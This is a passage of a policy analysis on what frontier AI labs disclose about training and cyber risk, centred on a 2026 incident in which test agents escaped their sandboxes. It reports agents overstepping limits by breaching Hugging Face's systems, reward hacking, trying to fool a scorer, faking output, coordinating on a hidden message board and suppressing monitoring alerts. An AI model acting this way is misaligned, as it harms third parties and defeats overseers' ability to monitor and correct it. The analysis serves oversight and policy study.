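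The centre's strongest criticism is that the card's reassuring headline obscured some declines in safety. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic reports this result later in the card, so the criticism is about emphasis rather than concealment. Simula's article includes no response from Anthropic.

Simula reports that Anthropic added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider testing the public product might mistake the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. At the time of the article, outsiders couldn't run the models because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut them down for every user.

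Epoch AI used public evidence to answer the narrower question of whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the security community was divided and that some people, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, called the announcement a marketing stunt. The main dispute was whether older models could have done much the same.

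Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was much better at exploitation, partly because the newer, harder benchmarks showed large differences. The older benchmarks could not show the gap because both models already scored near the maximum.

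Epoch AI also adjusted for benchmarks whose highest achievable score is below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws allow an attacker to take control in the default setting. Astra later scored 42.4% on a revised version of the benchmark. If the same limit applies to that version, Astra solved 61–71% of the solvable challenges.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, the number of serious flaws reported across 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

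One partial check of Mythos Preview came from curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests the earlier tools had left little to find, but one unusually well-checked project can't show how the model would do elsewhere. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious.

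Someone would have to run old and new models on the same code with the same budget to separate the effect of skill from the effect of spending. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark at least tests its models on the same flaws, but Anthropic runs it itself.

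## What the 2026 incidents revealed that the reports had not

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a rare check on OpenAI's safety reports, because about two weeks earlier the company had published a system card for one of the two models involved. Later investigations explained much more about how training had affected the models' conduct than the card's section on training did. OpenAI itself learned some of this only by measuring it after the attack.

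### The attack and its scale

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, with cyber safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to control over parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

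Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on a shared internal service, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

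### What the GPT-5.6 card had told readers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, published on 26 June 2026, rates Sol as High in cyber capability but not Critical. OpenAI reports that Sol could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. Irregular's assessment of the same date also found clear limitations against hardened targets, according to *It was in the system card*.

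The attack doesn't prove either assessment wrong. OpenAI describes the systems the agents attacked as hardened, but Sol's part was small. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that agents running the internal model had already worked out, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. The card covers Sol and two smaller models, so readers couldn't have learned about the internal model's risks from it. A score for one agent working alone is also weak evidence of what hundreds of agents can do once they share their discoveries.

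The card was more useful on conduct. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low. But a low rate is less reassuring when a lab runs many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in these tests. If there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them.

The card's discussion of training consists of two general paragraphs and a note about comparing scores. OpenAI later reused the paragraph on reinforcement learning for Astra. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi called the card a light read by his standards and said it lacked many things that an Anthropic card includes.

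### What training had rewarded

The technical report gives much more detail about training. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work. When a task was impossible, however, persistence led agents to try methods that OpenAI had not allowed, and the habit of collaborating probably made it seem natural to use an improvised message board.

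OpenAI describes two cases in which training rewarded the wrong conduct. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded. In terms of the earlier worked example, the chance of detection was zero in both cases, so no penalty, however large, could have discouraged the shortcut.

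OpenAI then reviewed old training records and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. During at least one of these runs, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common throughout that run, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI's charts cover only certain training runs, and the one on probing covers only part of a run, so outsiders can't tell how typical the trends were.

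OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed. Like Xiaomi's figure for confirmed cheating, this leaves out any cheating the company did not observe, and the review after the attack found kinds of cheating that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI says most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's history, similar to Xiaomi's examples.

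The message board dated back to training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used what they learned from one another to reach the internet. OpenAI removed the board when it rebuilt the shared service in early July. But the internal model had trained while the board existed, and its agents set up a new one within three days of the rebuilt service going into use.

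This account of training comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it had trained and used the internal model. They also could not check OpenAI's report before it came out. The Decoder reports that METR called for a wider inquiry, in which independent investigators would examine whether misbehaviour could be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs.

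### Why the agents wanted to understand the scorer

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. In July, the usual explanation had been that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym, and OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

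Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden string that counts as success on any ExploitGym task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed the scorer would examine their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the string. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and many of them attacked Hugging Face in search of clues about it.

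The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because the motives overlapped and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

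The difference in motive matters for judging the risk of unauthorised action. A model that is only trying to get the answer may stop once it has it, but these agents kept going because they expected to be caught. A model that expects a penalty may try to avoid detection rather than work honestly, as the small coding model did in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained some faked output, all of it from small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely thought about human reviewers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a person.

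The missing check also affects how readers should interpret scores. If OpenAI's set-up accepted the correct string however the agent had obtained it, scores could include tasks the agent passed by cheating. The Astra card describes an AI judge that assesses whether the agent used the intended flaw, so OpenAI had apparently added such a check by September.

Other test conditions made the attack more likely. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These agents' conduct is therefore a poor guide to what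 customers would see, and low rates of model misconduct in customer use don't show that a lab's internal tests are safe.

### Warnings that did not lead to containment

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 card came out, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and the responders restoring it discovered that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI blocked that route and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

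Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance, and that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response.

*It was in the system card*, which its writer researched and drafted with help from Claude, argues more broadly that labs and evaluators had already measured and published the dangerous capability, but that nobody used those findings to decide how securely to contain the models during tests. Its main example is the Opus 5 card of 24 July, in which AISI reports that Opus 5 completed the simulated company break-in in eight of ten attempts, and judges that Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could all attack small, weakly protected company networks. The unsanctioned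 actions in AISI's own cyber test began the next day. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during cyber tests. A misunderstanding had left the internet accessible from a partner's test environment, and Anthropic said that Claude hadn't needed to find or exploit any complex flaws.

The argument fits AISI's case well, because the institute had assessed the models itself and deliberately left internet access on. It fits Anthropic's case less well. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April, so a card published in late July came too late to prevent all of the breaches. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview earlier in the year, though perhaps not before the first of these tests. For the attack on Hugging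 Face, the published evidence was more reassuring than alarming. The clearest warnings were inside OpenAI and concerned its agents' behaviour rather than their skill.

Models from Meta and Google were also involved in test incidents in 2026. The blog post counts seven disclosed incidents across the industry, five of them in misconfigured environments belonging to Irregular. Unintended internet access could endanger other people's systems, and it could also inflate a score, because a model might look up a solution. The incidents don't invalidate Irregular's published scores, but a test report should state both what the model could reach and what the testers meant it to reach.

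Outsiders also depend on labs to disclose incidents promptly. According to Homeland Security News Wire, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry over agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation, and acknowledged that the company should have told the government sooner.

### The planted-target test

OpenAI's response to the incident included a decoy test in which some tasks were impossible and the production safeguards could observe but not intervene. Astra never attacked the planted target, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't simply refused to take part. The Astra card gives GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate as 55.4%, slightly below the 56% OpenAI had announced two days earlier.

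OpenAI says in the card that it built no training environments aimed at this test. This is one of the few places where a lab gives readers the training fact they need to interpret a result. If Astra had practised on planted targets, its perfect record might show only that it had learned to recognise them. But the statement doesn't rule out training on similar situations. After the incident, OpenAI set out plans to train its models more heavily against actions that harm third parties, and to prepare them for messages from other agents over unverified channels. It doesn't say how much of this training Astra received before the test. Astra did carry out unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, which suggests that the improvement didn't extend to every new setting.

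The number of tests matters too, and OpenAI didn't give it when announcing the result. With no failures in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 tests or 0.3% for 1,000.

OpenAI expanded its caveats on 9 September, six days after publishing the card. It warned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider Astra's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The card's broader comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, shows a smaller improvement, with Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

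OpenAI has also stressed that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report adds that on 19 July a different unreleased model from Astra's family used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. OpenAI explains that this model had different post-training, the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing how the two models' post-training differed.

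### What earlier disclosure could have supplied

Some of these facts belong in a training record, but others would have appeared only in a fuller description of the tests or in an investigation after the event.

| Fact | When OpenAI knew | Could earlier training disclosure have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration | When it designed the training | Yes, in a report that covered unreleased models |
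| Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | Around 26 May, within one team | Yes, a month before the GPT-5.6 card |
| Cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training | After the attack | Only if OpenAI had reviewed its records sooner |
| Nobody checked how agents had solved ExploitGym tasks | When it set up the test | No, this belongs in the account of the test |
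| The shared service offered a route to the internet | By late May, in part | Partly, through incidents during training; a security review would have shown more |
| Hundreds of agents would work together to study the scorer | After the attack | No |

The events of May are the strongest case for earlier disclosure. An outsider who knew about them in June would have had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk of unauthorised action, and to ask why OpenAI was about to run tens of thousands of agents on a service that agents had already misused. That outsider still couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders, who knew more than any outsider would have, let the test continue.

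The increase in cheating is a harder case, because a lab can't disclose a trend it hasn't measured. OpenAI had the records but didn't analyse them for this trend until after the attack. Requiring labs to publish what they already knew would therefore not have revealed the increase, but requiring them to measure cheating throughout training might have. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to reinforcement learning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

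Chain-of-thought monitoring may become less informative. OpenAI could reconstruct what happened in training largely because the models wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

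## Who should see training details, and what the law requires

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI knew that agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Without publishing anything, OpenAI could have warned a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. The arguments for withholding training details weigh much more heavily against full publication than against confidential disclosure.

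Some of the necessary documents already exist. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its system card a public summary of a fuller internal report, so giving a regulator the full version should take little extra work. But that report covers the model's safeguards and wouldn't necessarily describe the training data and rewards that gave the model its cyber skills.

### Arguments for secrecy

Labs spend heavily to learn which training tasks work, and a rival that knew the results could skip the failed experiments. This is a good reason not to publish a full training recipe, but a weaker reason to withhold broad figures such as Xiaomi's, because knowing that 4% of the tasks concerned cybersecurity doesn't enable anyone to build those tasks. Xiaomi isn't a perfect precedent, since a company trying to catch up may gain more from attention than it loses by revealing secrets. For OpenAI or Anthropic,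 even a rough breakdown could show rivals where to invest.

A lab with that worry can still show the breakdown to someone who doesn't compete with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Auditors could read the most sensitive records at the lab and take no copies away. This would avoid gathering every lab's training records in one government office, which would be an attractive target for spies.

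Training details could also help someone build a model for attacks. The CyberFactory paper describes a method that nearly doubled a model's score on CyberGym. A leading lab's environments and records of successful attacks would probably help an attacker more. But most of what outsiders need to judge the risk is counts, dates, shares and success rates, which would be of little use to an attacker.

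Details of how a lab detects cheating are riskier to publish, because models can read them too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the ExploitGym paper, and they spent days trying to fool a check that the paper had led them to expect. If a lab published the weaknesses of its monitoring, a later model might learn about them from its training data. An auditor could study those weaknesses without the lab publishing them.

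A badly designed duty to disclose may also discourage labs from looking for problems. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 training attempts in which the model cheated and kept its reward. The first lab's detector catches 90% of them and the second's catches 20%. If the law makes both labs publish their confirmed cases, the first reports 900 and the second 200. The second lab looks safer because its detector is worse, so it has a reason not to improve the detector.

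California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack suggests that this worry is realistic, because the state relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A company that had searched its records less thoroughly would have had less to disclose. The state cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general also cites a report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

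Lawmakers could reduce the problem by asking for the detection rate as well as the number of cases. Labs can estimate that rate by testing their detectors on known examples, much as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. An outsider could then divide each lab's reported cases by its detection rate (900 by 0.9 and 200 by 0.2) and get 1,000 for both. This works only if the known examples resemble the real cheating, which a lab can't guarantee for kinds of cheating it has never seen. A law could also require labs to measure cheating throughout training, so that a lab couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for cheating.

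Confidential reporting would help somewhat, because telling a regulator damages a lab's reputation less than telling the public. But a lab's lawyers will be cautious about telling everything to a regulator that can sue the lab, which is one reason to consider independent auditors as well.

### Are capability tests enough?

One could also argue that outsiders don't need training details at all, because what a model does can harm people however it learned to do it. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system were enough to prove that it had a dangerous skill, and AISI discovered the model's unrequested supply-chain attacks by testing alone.

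This argument is persuasive when a test reveals a danger, because an evaluator who has watched a model take over a fully updated browser doesn't need to know which training exercises taught it to do so. The argument is much weaker when a test finds no danger, because the test may have missed a skill that the training records would show.

Tests also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in settings that nobody thought to test, and the clearest warning of the Hugging Face attack came from training. Testing a finished model can't show how much the lab plans to train the next one on security tasks.

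### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more information about training than any of the American laws discussed here. Developers must publish the summary of training content, the standard form that OpenAI completed for Astra. They must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

The documentation must describe the training process, its methods and the main design choices, as well as where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it. It must also explain what the model is "designed to optimise for". Of all the current rules, this requirement comes closest to making a lab disclose its reward design. But a developer could answer in general terms, and the Act doesn't specifically require disclosure of the penalty for cheating or the chance of detecting it.

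Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For the most capable models, signatories send the AI Office a report that covers how they developed the model, including the training method and data, and how this differs from the way they developed their other models. Cyber-offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

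That comparison with earlier models could show a regulator that a lab had doubled its security exercises between two releases, even if the public received the same general paragraph about both. But the code requires only a high-level description, so the report's usefulness depends on how much detail the AI Office demands. Signatories publish a summarised version only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Most outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI Office has received a detailed account of Astra's training or something close to the two paragraphs in the system card.

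### What American states require

California's SB 53 focuses on a model's risks rather than its training. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

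The transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It doesn't have to cover training data, RL environments or rewards, so a lab can comply with this part of the law without disclosing how its model learned to attack software.

SB 53 also has a high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many serious cyber-attacks cause less harm than that, so a lab could leave them out of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

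Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services information that the public doesn't receive, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could cover a model that is never released to customers. The developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't meet that definition, because no one has reported that it caused either. It might meet another definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

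SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator might later be able to obtain what the public couldn't read, but not training details that the developer never put in the document.

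A separate Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026 (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The summary must be high-level and include the data's sources, its approximate size and whether the developer used synthetic data. As with the European form, a developer could comply fully without disclosing how many of its training examples taught the model to exploit software.

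| Rule | What it asks about training | What it asks about cyber risk | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Types and sources of data | Nothing | The public |
| EU technical documentation | Methods, design choices, what the model optimises for, and the origin and selection of data | The developer's evaluations, for the most capable models | The AI Office, on request |
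| EU code of practice | A high-level account of the training method and data | An assessment of cyber-offence | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing in the transparency report | Assessments of catastrophic risk, and critical incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the datasets | Nothing | The public |

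New York and Illinois have passed related laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident. This helps the authorities respond but doesn't give them a training record. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could reveal more about training than a published report if the auditors can demand the relevant records.

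Under these laws' training-data rules, the public can find out where the data came from but not what the model learned from it. The rules on catastrophic risk require developers to disclose their conclusions, but don't require the training facts that would help a reader check them. Only the AI Office has a clear legal route to information about both training data and catastrophic risk.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

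On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, though neither law is specifically about disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

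The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. This partly describes normal practice in capability tests. The harder issue for OpenAI is whether it contained the models securely enough while the safeguards were off. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings OpenAI received in May and June give that claim some support.

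OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on the case. The article also notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and that nobody has separately confirmed them as 80 cyber-attacks.

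The dispute shows that it can be hard even for a state to obtain a company's records. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at about the start of October. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state now says that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

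The court case could produce the training record that the company's reports lack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, might lead to a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see that evidence if the two sides settle before trial, and OpenAI would probably ask the court to keep trade secrets sealed. Even a complete record would come long after the attack, too late to help anyone decide how securely to contain the models in July.

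The fixed penalties alone wouldn't deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court could count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI monitors and contains its agents could matter more than the penalties or the forfeited profits.

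The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Preserving them matters because OpenAI discovered the rise in cheating only by reviewing old training records.

### Building an argument that a model is not dangerous

A regulator that receives a training record needs a way to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* proposes one for cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template uses an "inability" argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model lacks the skill to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, regardless of its safeguards.

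The developer starts with that overall claim and breaks it down into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. There are four main steps:

1. The developer describes the ways in which the model could cause harm, called risk models. One might be that an attacker uses it to find and exploit a flaw in a widely used browser.
2. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the real attack.
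3. It defines the setting for each test, such as the tools, the computing budget and the amount of human help.
4. It uses the results to argue that the model couldn't carry out the attacks in the risk models.

The format makes it easier to see where an argument is weak. A reader might accept every test result but reject the conclusion because the tests were much easier or harder than a real attack. In an ordinary system card, the assumption that the tests are about as hard as a real attack can be difficult to find.

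The template can be tried out on the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the last of OpenAI's leading models that the company placed below the Critical threshold. That card makes what amounts to an inability argument. The Astra and GPT-6.2 cards aren't suitable, because OpenAI concluded that those models had reached the threshold.

| Sub-claim needed to show that Sol was below Critical | Public support | What is missing |
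|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the ways in which Sol could do Critical harm | Partial. OpenAI's framework names two conditions, one for exploits and one for whole operations | Evidence about many agents that share their discoveries |
| A Critical model would succeed at the proxy tasks | Partial. OpenAI and Irregular both tested Sol against hardened targets | A published score, or number of targets, that would have made Sol Critical |
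| The test settings drew out Sol's full ability | Weak. OpenAI's framework calls for strong elicitation | The tools Sol used in training, and its success rate on security tasks there |
| Sol failed because it lacked the skill | Partial. OpenAI and Irregular both found clear limits | Training results that could reveal refusals or deliberate underperformance |

The third sub-claim has the least support. Sol's low score on recent V8 flaws later doubled when OpenAI allowed longer runs. Readers of the original card couldn't have known how far the reported results fell short of what Sol could do with more time, though the higher score doesn't show that Sol was Critical.

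The gaps add up because the argument needs all four sub-claims to be true. If an outsider thought each was 90% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 66% (0.9⁴). Sol could still have been below Critical if one of them was false.

An argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities can fail if poor elicitation or refusals lowered its test scores. Contamination doesn't create this problem because it would only have raised them. A regulator reviewing such an argument should therefore ask about the model's training tools and its success rates on security tasks before asking which software flaws its training data described.

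An inability argument can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI declared Astra Critical less than ten weeks after it published the GPT-5.6 card. If a model may receive more training, a regulator would want a further sub-claim that the conclusion will hold until the next assessment. The lab's training plans would have to supply the evidence.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an outside assessment of how well labs test for danger. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas.

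In Risk Assessment, the area that includes dangerous-capability testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and misaligned behaviour. The reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly behind because its model cards had less detail.

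These are grades for risk assessment as a whole, not for cyber reporting. The area has six indicators:

- whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence
- how openly it describes its elicitation for those tests
- whether it runs human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm
- whether outside experts check its evaluations
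- whether outsiders test the model before release
- whether it pays people for finding flaws in its systems.

The reviewers could weigh these however they liked, so a C+ doesn't show how a company did on any one of them.

The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. For cyber risk, such a trial could help show whether Astra makes a novice dangerous or mainly speeds up experts. OpenAI's cyber tests don't measure this. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. The labs paid some outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

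The last finding looks more serious after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI. A test completed just before public release would have come too late. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, so its grades don't account for the attack or the later GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Astra cards.

None of the index's 37 indicators covers what a company discloses about its training data, RL environments or rewards. A lab could improve its Risk Assessment grade considerably without telling outsiders anything more about how its model acquired its cyber skill. The institute recommends measurable safety thresholds, which would help readers check a claim like the one about GPT-5.6 Sol. It also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful because it can't verify them independently.

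### Letting auditors see the record

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do that verification. They argue that publishing more isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The auditors would interview staff and have secure access to private information, including training processes, how the company divides its computing power, the model's internals and records of its decisions. Their access would depend on the scope of the audit and how much confidence it was meant to provide.

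Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much confidence an audit can provide. The similarly named levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues measure an evaluator's access. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all highly capable AI. At AAL-2, which they think the leading labs should aim for soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole company as well as its models.

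At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is possible yet, so auditors would have to trust the company on some points. For example, a company might hand over its training logs, but the auditors couldn't prove that the logs were complete.

An audit that covered OpenAI's training in May might have found the message board. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after serious incidents and major releases, with continuous automated checks in between, and they want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding that assumed the agents were isolated would have lapsed once they began to exchange messages. It is less certain that OpenAI would then have stopped its tests, since its own responders knew about a serious breach and let the work continue. Someone other than the auditor therefore needs the authority to act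 on the dangers an audit reports.

Auditors may also hesitate to publish bad news about a lab that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditing firms. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States. Building such a system would take time, and there may be too few people who understand both reinforcement learning and cyber-attacks.

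The labs have voluntarily promised part of this. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they committed to monitor models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee that monitoring, have an outside party assess these practices, and send the reports to an independent committee of the board. OpenAI and Anthropic had also said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

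That access could let evaluators read training records, but it might not cover all of them, because many employees of a large lab presumably can't see every reward program or dataset. How useful the evaluators are to outsiders will also depend on what they are allowed to publish.

The accord and the auditing proposal differ most in who learns the results. Under the accord, the outside assessor reports to a committee of the company's board. Brundage and colleagues would also give the board the full report, but would publish a summary or redacted version and, in some cases, send the full report to a regulator. A public summary could state how confident the auditors were, which training records they examined and whether those records supported the lab's conclusion about cyber risk, without revealing the records.
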